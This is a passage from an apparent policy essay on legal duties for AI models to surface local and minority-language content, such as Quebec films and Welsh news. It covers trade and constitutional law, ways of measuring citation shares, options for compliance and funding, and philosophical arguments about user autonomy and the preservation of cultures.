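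Curran also wants platforms to need broadcasters' consent to use their content. This is compatible with a duty to surface that content, as long as the law covers cases where a broadcaster refuses. Some publishers, such as the BBC, restrict automated collection of their pages. If a publisher could do this and still demand visibility, an assistant might be unable to comply. A fair rule would either excuse the assistant or require the publisher to make its pages available on reasonable terms.

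The broadcasters have a commercial interest in this because prominence brings them audiences. General interest is also a different category from local content. Public broadcasters make many programmes in smaller languages, and the speech mentions local languages as one of their strengths. But a rule for established broadcasters would not help a Basque novelist or a small Breton-language news site.

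### Playing the station someone asked for

The United Kingdom already has a narrow law on voice assistants. Part of the Media Act 2024 covers services that let people choose internet radio stations by spoken command, such as Amazon's Alexa on a smart speaker. When someone asks for a station run by the BBC or licensed by Ofcom, the media regulator, the service has to play it. The provider can't charge the station for this or put its own adverts in front of the stream. A station can also ask to be played through a particular route, such as the BBC's own app.

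The Act imposes these duties on a service, including one run by Amazon or Google, only after the government has designated it in regulations. The government bases that decision on advice from Ofcom about how many people use the service for radio.

The British duty applies only when a user asks for a station. A Welsh speaker who asks for BBC Radio Cymru must get it, and a smart speaker that kept mishearing the Welsh name would presumably break the rule. Someone who asks for "some music" gets whatever the company chooses, so the duty doesn't help people find stations they have never heard of. Quebec's law is aimed at people who aren't searching for the work.

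Compliance is much easier to check, because an inspector can ask a speaker for fifty stations and count how many it plays. The rule also restricts users very little, since it makes the assistant do what they asked. A similar rule for chat assistants could require that when someone asks what a named newspaper reported, the assistant uses that newspaper or says that it can't. Few people would object to such a rule, but it wouldn't change the teenager's list of films.

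Article 20 of the European Media Freedom Act, which applies from May 2027, also gives users the right to easily change the settings, including the defaults, of any device or interface that controls access to audio and video programmes. If a television's home screen favours the maker's own streaming service, the owner must be able to rearrange the screen. The right would probably extend to a car assistant that picks radio stations. It is less likely to cover an assistant that only recommends films in text, because such an assistant doesn't control access to them.

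The Media Freedom Act lets users decide what comes first, but it leaves room for national prominence rules, under which the state chooses the starting point. A law could put national channels on the first screen and still let users move them. For an assistant, this would mean showing local works by default and letting users turn them off. Most people never change a default, so whoever sets it would still have much influence over what they see.

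### American trade complaints

The American government has objected to Canada's rules for digital companies for years, often successfully. In June 2025, Canada withdrew a 3% tax on certain digital revenues the day before the first payment was due, to help its trade talks with the United States. Beaudoin and colleagues take this and Ottawa's retreat on streaming payments as evidence that Ottawa gives way under pressure. Any duty on assistants would fall mainly on American companies and would invite the same objections.

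The legal complaint would rest on the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico. Its digital trade chapter forbids each country from treating the others' digital products less favourably than similar products. A rule that moved American films down a list to make room for Quebec ones appears to do this.

Canada replies that the agreement exempts its cultural industries, which include film, music, publishing and broadcasting. But even if this defence succeeds, the exemption allows the United States to retaliate with measures of equivalent commercial effect. The agreement's list of cultural industries also doesn't include AI assistants. Canada could argue that a rule on film recommendations concerns the film industry, whichever company makes the recommendation, but nobody has tested this argument.

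Quebec's decision to protect a language might help it defend the rule against trade challenges. A rule that favours works in French doesn't discriminate by nationality on its face, because it applies equally to a French-language film made in Louisiana. But trade lawyers would point out that in practice nearly all the benefit would go to films from Quebec and France. The committee's proposal to count the creators' origin and the place of production would make the rule better at supporting Quebec culture but easier to attack as discrimination.

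Renegotiating the agreement could remove the defence altogether. Beaudoin and colleagues want Quebec to have its own representatives in the Canadian delegation and access to all the relevant documents. They say it has neither.

Companies can also respond without their government's help. Canada's Online News Act required platforms to pay news publishers for using their articles. Meta refused, and since 2023 it has blocked Canadian news on Facebook and Instagram. Google threatened to do the same, then agreed to pay about C$100 million a year in exchange for changes in how the law applied. An AI company that disliked a rule on films could stop its assistant from recommending films in Quebec. Quebec has about nine million people, so the company would lose little. The teenager would then get no list at all, or would use a foreign assistant that ignored the law.

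### Ottawa's power over broadcasting

Canada's constitution gives the federal government exclusive power over communications networks that cross provincial borders. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that Quebec couldn't license cable television companies, even those operating only within the province, because they were part of a larger broadcasting system. Streaming companies could use this precedent to challenge Quebec's discoverability law.

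Beaudoin and colleagues reply that a cultural activity keeps its constitutional nature when it moves online, just as a digital book is still a book. Provinces have long regulated culture. The four members include a constitutional lawyer and a former Quebec culture minister, so they know the subject well but are hardly neutral on it.

Some case law also supports Quebec. The Supreme Court allowed the province to ban cartoon advertising aimed at children, even on television, because the law regulated advertisers in general and affected broadcasters only indirectly. The same reasoning could protect a Quebec rule that applied to everyone who sells or recommends cultural works, including bookshops. But the current law is written specifically for digital platforms, and a quota on what streaming services must offer resembles what the federal regulator already does.

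Quebec may find it legally easier to regulate assistants than streaming services. The federal Broadcasting Act doesn't count material made up mostly of text as a programme, so a written list of films is probably not broadcasting, and the federal regulator would then have no rule for Quebec's to contradict. A company could still argue that an online service available across Canada is a federal matter regardless of what it transmits. Provinces are responsible for consumer protection, which might give Quebec a stronger basis for requiring assistants to disclose how they choose recommendations than for dictating what they recommend.

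### Compelled speech

The First Amendment would make it difficult to pass a surfacing duty in the United States, such as a Louisiana law requiring assistants to suggest music in Cajun French. It restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, because the choice of what to print belonged to the editors.

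In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court applied similar reasoning to social media. A platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. An AI company could make a stronger version of this argument about its film recommendations, because the assistant writes the list in its own words. A reader may well see the list as the product's own selection of the best films.

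One reply is that governments have made private companies carry local content before. In 1997 the US Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, partly because the companies controlled which channels reached people's homes. If a few assistants became the main way people find films, a government could argue that they have similar control. But the Court accepted the cable law because it considered the law neutral about content. A law that picked out films by their language or subject would be harder to defend.

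The other reply is that an assistant's output may not be the company's speech. The majority in *Moody* deliberately did not address feeds that respond only to what users do. In a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025, at an early stage, to hold that a chatbot's words were protected speech. The question remains open, but a company that denies responsibility for what its model writes will find it awkward to claim the same text as its own expression.

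Disclosure rules stand a better chance in American courts, which sometimes allow the government to make businesses disclose factual and uncontroversial information. A required notice that an assistant favours English-language sources might qualify if the claim were well established, but a required label describing a list of films as culturally biased probably wouldn't.

Canada's constitution protects freedom of expression, as the American one does, but it allows limits that a government can justify. In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a Quebec law that required shop signs to be in French only. The court added that Quebec could have required French to be markedly predominant, because French was under threat and such a rule would have left room for other languages. By this standard, a law that made assistants include some French-language works among their suggestions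 would have a good chance in court, as long as it didn't exclude English-language works.

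## How a requirement could work in practice, and the alternatives

No government has yet written detailed rules on when an assistant should include a local source or work. Such rules would have to settle at least five points. Here is how a government might settle them for Wales, which has its own language and news outlets.

| Point to settle | A workable choice for Wales | The difficulty that remains |
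|---|---|---|
| Which services | Assistants above a set number of monthly users in Wales | Assistants inside cars, phones and other apps are hard to count |
| What counts as local | Pages first written in Welsh, and pages from publishers with a newsroom in Wales | Someone has to keep the list of publishers up to date |
| What triggers the duty | A question in Welsh, or a question about Wales in any language | It is often unclear whether a question is about Wales |
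| What to measure | The Welsh share of citations against the Welsh share of relevant pages | Someone has to judge which pages are relevant |
| Who audits | A regulator with its own test questions and access to company data | Test questions miss personalised answers, and logs of real ones are private |

The trigger for the requirement matters most because it decides whose answers change. A location trigger would cover everyone in Wales, including people asking how to fix a tap. Language is easier to detect, and someone who asks a question in Welsh can probably read Welsh sources. But a language trigger would miss the many speakers of small languages who write to assistants in a bigger one, as the students from Curaçao and Aruba did.

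A requirement triggered by topic would cover a Welsh speaker who asks in English about a threatened village school. It would also help someone who reads only English, since the assistant can summarise a Welsh report in English. The mildest requirement would apply only when a user explicitly asks for Welsh sources, so it would help only people who think to ask.

Using a request's language and topic to decide which local content to surface would probably work well for news and factual questions. It would work less well for recommendations, because a request in French for five good films isn't about any place. A rule on films would therefore have to use location.

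### Counting Welsh citations

Suppose someone asks about a planned wind farm in west Wales, and 20 web pages are relevant, of which four (20%) are in Welsh. The assistant cites ten pages, of which one (10%) is in Welsh. Dividing 10% by 20% gives a ratio of 0.5, which means the Welsh share of the citations is half the Welsh share of the relevant pages.

A 30% quota would require three Welsh citations. The assistant could meet this quota here because four relevant Welsh pages exist. If only one of the 20 pages were in Welsh, the assistant would have to add two Welsh pages that don't answer the question, or two that were machine-translated from English.

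A rule could set a minimum for the ratio instead. The table compares a 30% quota with a minimum ratio of 0.8, rounded up to whole citations, for an answer that cites ten of 20 relevant pages.

| Relevant pages in Welsh | Welsh citations under a 30% quota | Welsh citations under a 0.8 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 3, all unsuitable | 0 |
| 1 of 20 | 3, two of them unsuitable | 1 |
| 4 of 20 | 3 | 2 |
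| 12 of 20 | 3 | 5 |

The quota is too high for topics with little Welsh coverage and too low for topics with a lot. The last row might represent a question about the National Eisteddfod, a yearly festival of Welsh-language poetry and music. An assistant could comply by citing three Welsh pages out of ten, although an even-handed choice would include about six.

One answer proves very little under either rule. If four of the 20 pages were in Welsh, an assistant that picked ten at random would cite at most one Welsh page 29% of the time. Over 200 such questions, random picks would almost always average between 1.8 and 2.2 Welsh citations per answer, so an average of one would be clear evidence of bias against Welsh pages. A regulator should therefore judge averages rather than individual answers.

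The ratio also depends on who finds the relevant pages. Suppose the assistant's own search finds all 16 English pages but only two of the four Welsh ones. Measured against those 18 pages, the Welsh share of supply is 11% and the ratio is 0.9, so the assistant passes because its search missed half the Welsh pages. The auditor needs an independent pool, drawn from several search engines and from newspapers' own archives, with Welsh readers to judge relevance. Reading 20 pages for each of 200 questions, at two minutes a page, would take about 133 hours, and perhaps several times as long once the irrelevant pages are included. A small office could do this much reading once a year.

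Companies could still game the measure by attaching a Welsh citation to a sentence drawn entirely from an English page, so the auditor would have to check a sample of citations against the statements they are attached to. The auditor should also test the consumer product, since Nguyen and colleagues found quite different shares of local pages in consumer products and in the models the same companies rent to developers.

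### How a company could comply

The simplest change is to search in more than one language. When a question is in Welsh or about Wales, the assistant searches in both Welsh and English and merges the results. This might have prevented the error over Indian sailors, where a question in Hindi returned only English pages.

A common way to merge ranked lists of Welsh and English pages is to score each page 1/(60 + its position in its list). The top page in each list scores 1/61 and the second scores 1/62, so the merged list alternates between Welsh and English. This gives the model Welsh pages, but it treats the best Welsh page as equal to the best English one even when the Welsh page is barely relevant.

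Re-ranking can favour local pages without pushing poor ones to the top. A second model reads each page alongside the question and scores its relevance, and the company can add a small bonus to the scores of local pages. Say an English page scores 0.82, a good Welsh page 0.78 and a poor Welsh page 0.35. With a bonus of 0.05, the good Welsh page moves to the top at 0.83 and the poor one stays near the bottom at 0.40. The bonus limits how much relevance can be lost by choosing a local page, whereas a quota sets no such limit.

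How results are ranked also matters. In the Senedd's *Cymraeg for all?* (2026), a report by a committee of the Welsh parliament, the researcher Daniel Cunliffe says app stores make Welsh apps hard to find by ranking apps by popularity. If half a million Welsh speakers all used a Welsh app and 1% of 60 million people used an English one, the English app would still rank higher, with 600,000 users. Ranking by popularity among people who use Welsh would put the Welsh app first, and the same change would help Welsh pages in an assistant's search.

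Localised instructions are cheaper still. A developer can add hidden text to each conversation that tells the model, for instance, to consider Quebec works when someone in Quebec asks in French for films. This is a form of cultural prompting, which helps for some countries and backfires for others, so a company would have to test it in each place. It also can't make a model recommend a film that wasn't covered in its training data, unless the assistant searches.

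Few people look for a user setting. The Welsh Government had this problem with its own staff and built an app, Cymraeg mewn Clic ("Welsh in a click"), that makes it easier for them to use Welsh across their work laptops. The first time someone writes in Welsh, an assistant could ask whether to prefer Welsh sources when good ones exist.

### The cost in accuracy

Nobody seems to have measured how a surfacing rule would affect an assistant's accuracy, but the citation experiments allow a rough estimate. Llama 3.3 cited the correct page about 86% of the time when the page was in English and 67% when it was in Swahili. Suppose an answer cites a page for each of ten statements, and a rule switches three of those citations from English pages to Swahili ones. The expected number of correct citations would fall from 8.6 to 8.0, or to 8.3 if the three pages were in French.

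Stronger models would lose less. GPT-5.5 almost always found the useful article in the five languages tested, so its loss in those languages might be too small to notice. The estimate also assumes that the English and local pages contain the same information. When the local page has better information, citing it makes the answer more accurate.

A regulator could limit the damage from misread pages by applying the requirement one language at a time. An assistant would have to cite pages in Welsh or Igbo, for example, only after it passed a reading test in that language. A company could avoid the duty by neglecting the language, so the rule would also need a deadline for passing the test.

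### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, and until recently it had its own edition of Wikipedia. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a member of the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions explains why the committee accepted a proposal to close the site. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translators, at first experimental Greenlandic ones and later tools such as Google Translate, had supplied much of the text and often produced nonsense, such as a population of 41 for Canada.

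Counting pages would have shown that a Greenlandic encyclopaedia existed, and a quota for Greenlandic citations would have sent readers to it. The quota would also have rewarded anyone who generated more such pages, because a quota creates demand for pages whether or not there are people to write them.

The harm may spread to the models themselves. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, a 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, warns that bad translations in a small language's Wikipedia could teach models bad grammar, because models learn the language partly from that site. People then paste the models' output back into Wikipedia. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the Inuktitut edition, the magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages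 longer than several sentences contained some uncorrected machine translation.

It is unclear how much this has hurt the leading models. Their scores in African languages have risen steeply over the same period, perhaps because developers filter their data or have other text to use. A language as small as Greenlandic has far less other text, so the risk there is greater.

Greenlandic already lacked writers before AI made the problem worse. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, a blog post on the language's position, describes older pressures alongside the failed Greenlandic Wikipedia. Danish and English dominate the universities that Greenlanders attend in Denmark, and legal documents are often in Danish. A rule for assistants would not change these conditions.

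Similar tools have worked better in Wales. The National Library of Wales combined open data, AI and human editing to create more than 1,000 articles about people in film and television for the Welsh Wikipedia. The praise for the project comes from the government that paid for it, so an independent check of the articles would be useful. Still, Welsh has editors who can catch mistakes, and an assistant can draw on the articles when a Welsh speaker asks about an actor.

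Carl Morris, who gave evidence to the Senedd committee, warned that companies with no stake in Welsh could flood the web with poor machine-written text in the language, which would "drown out the important things" people in Wales want to publish. 404 Media has reported that Wikipedia banned AI-generated content, and that AI-translated articles had sources swapped or paragraphs added from unrelated material. Such a ban protects a language edition only if that edition has editors to enforce it.

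A surfacing rule should count only pages written or checked by someone who knows the language. Software can't reliably tell these pages from others, so a list of publishers with named editors would be more practical than a detector. Such a list would favour established outlets over individual bloggers, which is a disadvantage for languages in which bloggers do much of the writing.

### Paying for language data

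Public money can increase the supply of good text without regulating what assistants show. The Welsh Government invested £2.5 million in Welsh-language technology between 2018 and mid-2024, or only about £400,000 a year, according to Government Transformation's *New Welsh government language partnership with OpenAI*.

The funding has produced resources that anyone can use. The Welsh Government's *Welsh language technology and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that a Bangor University project published over 440,000 matched Welsh and English segments in 2024–25 and built a Welsh version of Meta's Llama 3 model. The following year's edition (2026) reports nearly half a million new sentences, about five times as many as the Sinhala, Tamil and English collection holds. Wales has an advantage because its public bodies routinely publish in both languages, which creates matched text as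 a by-product.

Training on official documents helps a model translate official prose, but those documents contain little about Welsh novels, pop music or television. Other grants support work closer to local content, such as Mapio Cymru, which adds Welsh place names to the free map OpenStreetMap. Mapio Cymru has supplied data for the Senedd's constituency map, and its website had over a million unique visits in a year. This is some of the clearest evidence that publicly funded Welsh data reaches ordinary users, although it reaches them through maps rather than assistants.

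The funding is also fragile. Canolfan Bedwyr, Bangor's centre for Welsh-language services and technology, receives £350,000 a year from the Welsh Government, a figure set in 2018. It told the committee that yearly grants make planning difficult, and that data protection rules often delay the sharing of public-sector text. Cynog Prys, an academic who also gave evidence, said Welsh trails Catalan, which has more speakers, and Basque, which has more resources.

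What to fund depends on the goal, since making a language searchable takes less data than building a chatbot that speaks it. CODI's 2026 framework is meant to help communities make this choice themselves. It also covers ownership and consent, which communities largely give up when they release data under an open licence. The Welsh Government lets anyone reuse what it funds, which suits a government trying to attract developers. An Indigenous community whose recordings include private or sacred stories may well prefer to keep control of them.

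### Wales's agreements with OpenAI and Cosine

Wales has also tried to work directly with developers. In June 2024 it announced a data partnership with OpenAI in *ChatGPT learns Welsh* (2024). Six months later, the Welsh Government's *AI and the Welsh language* (2024) reported that the partnership had so far focused on sharing open data. The government later said that it had shared resources that were already free for anyone to use, and that OpenAI had transcribed Welsh handwriting in a joint project with the National Library.

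ChatGPT writes good Welsh, and Prys told the Senedd committee that its quality "speaks volumes about the success of the technological strategy". The claim is plausible, since open Welsh data must have helped somewhat. But it is hard to separate the effect of the partnership from that of the data, which OpenAI could have used without any agreement, or from the general improvement in models. There is also no standard test score for Welsh to compare before and after the partnership.

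The second agreement, with the London company Cosine, came in September 2026. *Wales is trying to teach AI to speak Welsh. Again* (Peters, 2026) notes its resemblance to the OpenAI deal. News reports, including *Welsh Government partners with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI* (Stubbs, 2026), describe the government as providing data, resources and expertise for Cosine's Lumen model. The Welsh Government (2025) describes its role more modestly on a page of updates it started in 2025, saying it will "signpost" Cosine to publicly available resources and data.

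Ordinary Welsh speakers may never use Lumen. Cosine is building the British version, Lumen Sovereign, for "critical sectors", according to *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026), and the partners helping to design it include BAE Systems, HSBC and BT. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that it will run entirely inside customers' own systems and that Cosine aims to have it ready by the end of 2026. If the Welsh work goes into that version, it could help a bank or a hospital answer customers in Welsh, but it would not change what ChatGPT tells someone who asks about Welsh bands.

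Both agreements concern how well a model understands and writes Welsh, and neither, as announced, commits a company to cite Welsh newspapers or recommend Welsh films. A government could ask for such commitments in exchange for data, but Wales has little to bargain with because it has already released the data to everyone. A government could instead hold back something developers want, such as a broadcaster's archive, and offer it on conditions.

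### Buying assistants and licensing news

A public body that buys an assistant can write its language needs into the contract. A Welsh health board could require the assistant to answer as accurately in Welsh as in English and to look first at Welsh health services when it searches. The board could test both before paying, which is much simpler than enforcing requirements on a product that millions of people use for all kinds of tasks.

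Public bodies in Wales already have to meet legal standards for the services they offer in Welsh, and the Senedd committee wants the government to update those standards for new technology. Buyers also have more to choose from, including a Welsh-language model from University College London, Bangor University and the chip company NVIDIA that, according to Nation.Cymru, is intended for hospitals, schools, shops and broadcasters. The Welsh Government's *UNESCO highlights Wales' global leadership in supporting languages in the digital age* reports that in September 2026 UNESCO published a toolkit for multilingual digital services, adapted from Welsh guidance. Other governments could take contract terms from the toolkit.

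The measurable results so far are mostly in office software. Microsoft Teams can now transcribe a meeting in Welsh and English at the same time, after the Welsh Government worked with Microsoft on bilingual features. A staff member at the Welsh Language Commissioner's office uses the transcripts with Microsoft's Copilot to draft minutes and calls the results very impressive, although the government chose that testimonial. A contract covers only the product the public body buys, so the public version changes only if the developer decides to reuse the work.

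Language commissioners worry that public bodies will buy AI for minority-language speakers and keep human staff for everyone else. Tuairisc.ie's *Fainic curtha ag coimisinéirí teanga faoi úsáid na hintleachta saorga*, an Irish-language news report, quotes Ontario's French-language services commissioner, Carl Bouchard, who argues that the two groups should get the same kind of service. Canolfan Bedwyr made a similar point to the Senedd about artificial voices. A purchasing rule could address this concern by allowing a Welsh chatbot only where the English service is also a chatbot.

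Licensing addresses a different obstacle, the limits that publishers such as the BBC put on what AI companies can collect. Under a licence, the company pays for access and can agree to cite and link to the articles. OpenAI has signed such deals with large European publishers, including Le Monde, Axel Springer and the Spanish group Prisa. Volunteers often run Welsh-language village newspapers, which have nobody to negotiate a licence.

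A collective licence could solve this, with one body granting access to every local paper for a set fee, much as French radio stations can play any record. The government could make the licence conditional on citations, which would surface some local content without a quota. Publishers receive money under the existing deals, but it is hard to tell from outside the companies whether readers now see licensed outlets more often in answers.

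### Localization that companies choose

Companies already do a good deal without a legal duty. Microsoft added Welsh and Catalan to Copilot, OpenAI worked on Icelandic, and most developers' models have improved in African languages. In the Welsh Government's announcement of a partnership with OpenAI, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said the company wants its models to understand as many languages and cultures as possible.

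These efforts mostly improve the assistant's command of a language. Published principles on pluralism mostly concern opinions. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, says they should give a fair account of significant viewpoints on disputed questions, but it doesn't specify whose films or newspapers an assistant should mention. With little effort, a company could also publish the share of its assistant's citations that go to pages in each language, next to the assistant's test scores. Outsiders could then see whether a model that reads Hindi well also cites Hindi pages.

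Voluntary effort also depends on which companies take an interest. The Welsh Government offers every company the same free data, yet the Senedd committee heard that Amazon and Apple had not tried to develop Welsh in their products. The committee concluded that hoping they will eventually do so "is not a viable strategy", and said the government should consider legislation where commercial platforms refuse to provide Welsh. Its example was banking apps, where a translated menu is enough to comply. To make Welsh content more visible, it suggested only that the government support partners who work with developers, and it accepted that much of the problem may be outside the government's powers.

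## User autonomy and cultural preservation: the arguments

Better data on what assistants cite would help a government draft a law on local content, but wouldn't settle whether users should have to accept the law for the sake of a language. Political philosophers have debated this kind of question since the 1980s, usually about schools, official languages and self-government. Some of their arguments also apply to a teenager asking an assistant for five films, and others apply less well than they first seem to.

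### Culture as the source of options

The Canadian philosopher Kymlicka (2016) holds that individual autonomy depends on having "a cultural context of choice". This is a liberal case for protecting minority cultures, because it values them for what they do for individuals. De Schutter reconstructs the first three steps below from Kymlicka's books in *The Liberal Linguistic Turn*. The fourth, about equality, comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010).

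1. People are free only if they can choose how to live from a range of options.
2. They learn what the options are, and why any of them matters, through a language and a culture.
3. Anyone who values freedom therefore has a reason to secure people's access to a culture.
4. Members of a minority can lose this access through bad luck, while the majority gets it free, so the majority should share the cost of protecting it.

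The second step supports discoverability less than it seems to, because Kymlicka is concerned with the language and shared practices of a whole society, which is much more than a list of films. A teenager who has never heard of a Quebec film can neither choose it nor reject it. But one who goes to school in French in Montreal already has that language and those practices, and five American titles don't take them away. The argument is stronger for someone who reads only Hausa and gets poor answers in it, because that person loses access to many options at once.

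Critics have often replied that any culture can give people options, so a minority's members would still have them, and perhaps have more, if they could move into the majority's culture. French revolutionaries reasoned this way. In 1794 the Abbé Grégoire, who agreed that language shapes thought, presented a report on the need to wipe out France's regional languages so that all citizens would have the same ideas and opportunities.

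De Schutter answers that people have already made their life choices within a particular culture. Someone who has spent thirty years writing novels in Welsh can't carry that career over into English. De Schutter accepts that this argument protects people already living such lives, and doesn't rule out introducing their children to another culture. Slow change over generations may even serve other values, such as equality. The argument therefore gives the most support to requiring assistants to surface minority-language content for people like the Welsh novelist, and the least to requiring it for teenagers, whose tastes are still forming and whose viewing worries Quebec most.

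Kymlicka's own answer is that people's sense of who they are ties them to their own culture. The political theorist Brian Barry rejected arguments of this kind. On his view, culture affects which opportunities people want to take but doesn't remove any, so the teenager is still free to type "Quebec films". Defenders of minority rights reply that people must be able to take an opportunity without an unreasonable burden. Typing two words is easy, but the teenager has to know that there is something worth asking for.

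### When each speaker's choice wears a language down

Another argument for a requirement is that people can lose a language they want to keep. In *The linguistic territoriality principle*, Van Parijs (2010) argues that people learn a language better the more they expect to use it, and that people in a mixed group tend to speak the language that excludes the weakest speaker least. Three Flemings and a French speaker will usually speak French, because even the Fleming with the worst French knows it better than the French speaker knows Dutch. Dutch then gets less practice, and the next conversation is more likely to be in French. Van Parijs calls this Laponce's law ("the kinder the people, the unkinder the languages"), after Jean Laponce, who studied it in Canada.

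Speakers can't easily stop their language's decline through individual resolve. Parents who want the language to survive may still send their child to a school that teaches in the dominant one, since one child makes no difference. If other parents think the same way, the language declines although none of them wanted it to.

The same could happen with assistants. Suppose 1,000 people speak both a local language and English, and each gains 2 units of well-being from using English because the answers are slightly better. Each person who uses the local language adds 0.005 units to the well-being of all 1,000, by giving publishers a reader and developers a reason to improve their local-language assistants. If everyone uses the local language, each person gets 5. If one person switches to English, that person gets almost 7, so everyone has a reason to switch, but if they all do, each gets only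 2. All 1,000 would be better off under a rule that kept them from switching.

Van Parijs concludes that the law should make each language the public language of some territory. His ultimate reason is equal dignity, because speakers whose language always gives way have a lower status than those whose language never does. He does not consider linguistic diversity intrinsically good.

Assistants differ from people in ways that weaken the case for compulsion. A Dutch speaker who refuses to speak French to a French colleague is unfriendly, and Van Parijs considers this the more important reason why voluntary effort fails. A user can insist on Papiamentu with a chatbot without offending it. A developer can also change which language suits both sides best. Suppose a student's Papiamentu is 9 out of 10 and their English 8, while the assistant's are 6 and 10. English is the better choice, because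 the less fluent of the two scores 8 in English and only 6 in Papiamentu. If the developer raises the assistant's Papiamentu to 9, Papiamentu becomes the better choice, without any rule about what the student must do.

The argument also concerns language much more than cultural works. Van Parijs observes that a weak language is vulnerable in a way that cooking habits are not, because people use it to communicate. A person can eat biryani alone, but needs someone else to speak Welsh with. Van Parijs even favours a ban on dubbing, so that people learn English cheaply from films. A list of five American films with French subtitles would fit that policy well. The argument therefore supports a duty on assistants to work properly in the local language.

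The calculation above also assumes that speakers value the language's survival more than better answers. Some don't, like the Ugandan learners who chose English for a course because they had studied in it. If most speakers are like them, there is no trap, and a rule would impose a preference they don't have. A vote among the speakers would be better evidence of what they want than their daily choices, which look the same whether or not there is a trap.

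### Defaults that already steer

Opponents of a requirement often assume that without one, users get what they asked for. Defenders reply that an assistant asked for five films must choose which five to name, that any selection favours some works over others, and that many users will accept it. They conclude that the law would replace one biased selection with another rather than override a neutral one.

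Kymlicka makes a similar point about governments. A state can do without an official religion, but it has to run its schools and offices in some language, so it can't be neutral about language. If it does nothing to support other languages, the majority's language keeps its advantage.

Arguments about states may not fully apply to companies, because a user can leave an assistant more easily than a citizen can leave a country, though this helps less if the alternatives give similar answers. Some selections are also better than others, even if none is neutral. A list based on what this teenager would enjoy serves the teenager better than one based on what American web pages mention most, and might also serve the teenager better than one that a ministry designed.

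However, today's tilt deserves little deference. If it comes from the mix of languages on the web and the feedback in post-training, users didn't choose it, and the company probably didn't either. Mwesigwa observes that people often mistake what is statistically probable for what is culturally appropriate. Changing such a default doesn't override anyone's decision. That answers an objection, but it gives no reason to favour Quebec films over Korean ones, so supporters of a requirement must find that reason in one of the other arguments.

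### Mixing cultures

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects the idea that people need a culture of their own to choose from. UMass Boston's *Barry's criticisms of multiculturalism*, a teaching handout, contrasts two models in Waldron's work, "one person: one culture" and "one person: many fragments". Waldron argues that most people now build their identities from pieces of many cultures, and that those cultures are already mixtures. People therefore need cultural material, but they don't need any one culture to stay intact. A state that tries to preserve a culture risks favouring a supposedly pure version of it and making it less adaptable.

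In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, Waldron also raises the political worry that communal loyalties are as much "ancient hatreds of one's neighbors" as old traditions of culture.

A teenager in Montreal who likes Korean horror, French rap and Hollywood comedies fits the second model well, as do many works that a law would have to classify, such as Villeneuve's *Arrival*. A requirement with a strict definition of local content would rest on the assumption that these mixtures are rarer than they are.

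Kymlicka replies that borrowed material becomes meaningful to people only when it enters the shared life of their own society. The Grimms' fairy tales came from Germany, but American children know them as part of American culture. He adds that the aim of minority rights is to let people continue their culture for as long as they wish, without preventing it from changing.

Another reply accepts Waldron's model. People can only mix what they come across, and a teenager whose assistant always suggests American films has fewer fragments to pick from. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered*, a critique of Kymlicka, argues that people can fully evaluate their own values only by comparing them with those of other cultures. This supports a duty to show the teenager films from several places, including Quebec, rather than only Quebec films or only American ones.

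### Survival by persuasion

Quebec's policy has a stronger philosophical defence than Kymlicka's. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor regards the French language in Quebec as a good that the community holds in common and that deserves preservation for its own sake. On this view, the state may act now so that future generations will still think of themselves as French speakers. Habermas, in *Multiculturalism*, a book that grew out of Taylor's essay, objects that the state can't treat cultures like endangered species. The argument has four steps:

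1. A culture lasts by convincing the people who grow up in it to carry it on.
2. They can make it their own only if they are free to refuse it.
3. A state that guaranteed the culture's survival would have to take away this freedom.
4. The state may therefore make it possible for a culture to renew itself, but may not guarantee that it will.

A requirement to surface local content doesn't obviously break this rule. The teenager can ignore a Quebec film in the list, but can only be convinced by it if it comes up. Habermas accepts subsidies, infrastructure and even rights of self-administration for minority cultures, and thinks endangered Indigenous cultures have a special claim because of how the majority took over their countries. He also grants that laws always reflect the way of life of the people who make them, including in the choice of an official language.

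Habermas's argument rules out a law that measures success by what people end up choosing. If regulators required that 30% of the films people watched be local, assistants would have to keep pushing local films until users gave in. A minimum share of the films suggested leaves users free to choose, at least if they can ask for something else and get it. *Cultural Success*, a paper on cultural rights, distinguishes a right that exists to help a culture succeed from a right to the success itself. Supporters of quotas tend to treat the two as the same, but Habermas's objection does not rule out the first.

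Taylor's side can still reply that refusing local content can be harder to reverse than accepting it. If one generation turns away from English-language films, the next can easily go back to them. But if a generation stops speaking Innu, a language of Indigenous people in Quebec and Labrador, its children can't choose to accept or reject the language because they won't know it. This reply is strong for languages with few speakers but much weaker for Quebec cinema, whose films will still exist in twenty years even if few people watch them now.

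### Wider menus in more similar countries

The economist Tyler Cowen defends global trade in culture on grounds of diversity. In *The Fate of Culture*, he argues that trade often increases variety within societies while reducing variety across them. Suppose Quebec and Norway each make 10 films a year and watch only their own. If they start trading, people in both places can choose from 20 films, but the two places now offer the same 20. Cowen's 2002 book, as quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2012), describes such countries as "commonly diverse".

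Cowen thinks critics of globalization care too much about differences between countries, which a traveller notices, and too little about the choices residents have. Trade also helps some local arts. Inuit sculpture, for example, flourished after an outsider introduced soapstone carving in 1948 and buyers elsewhere wanted the carvings. On this view, rules like Canada's radio quotas keep a country distinct by narrowing what its people can hear.

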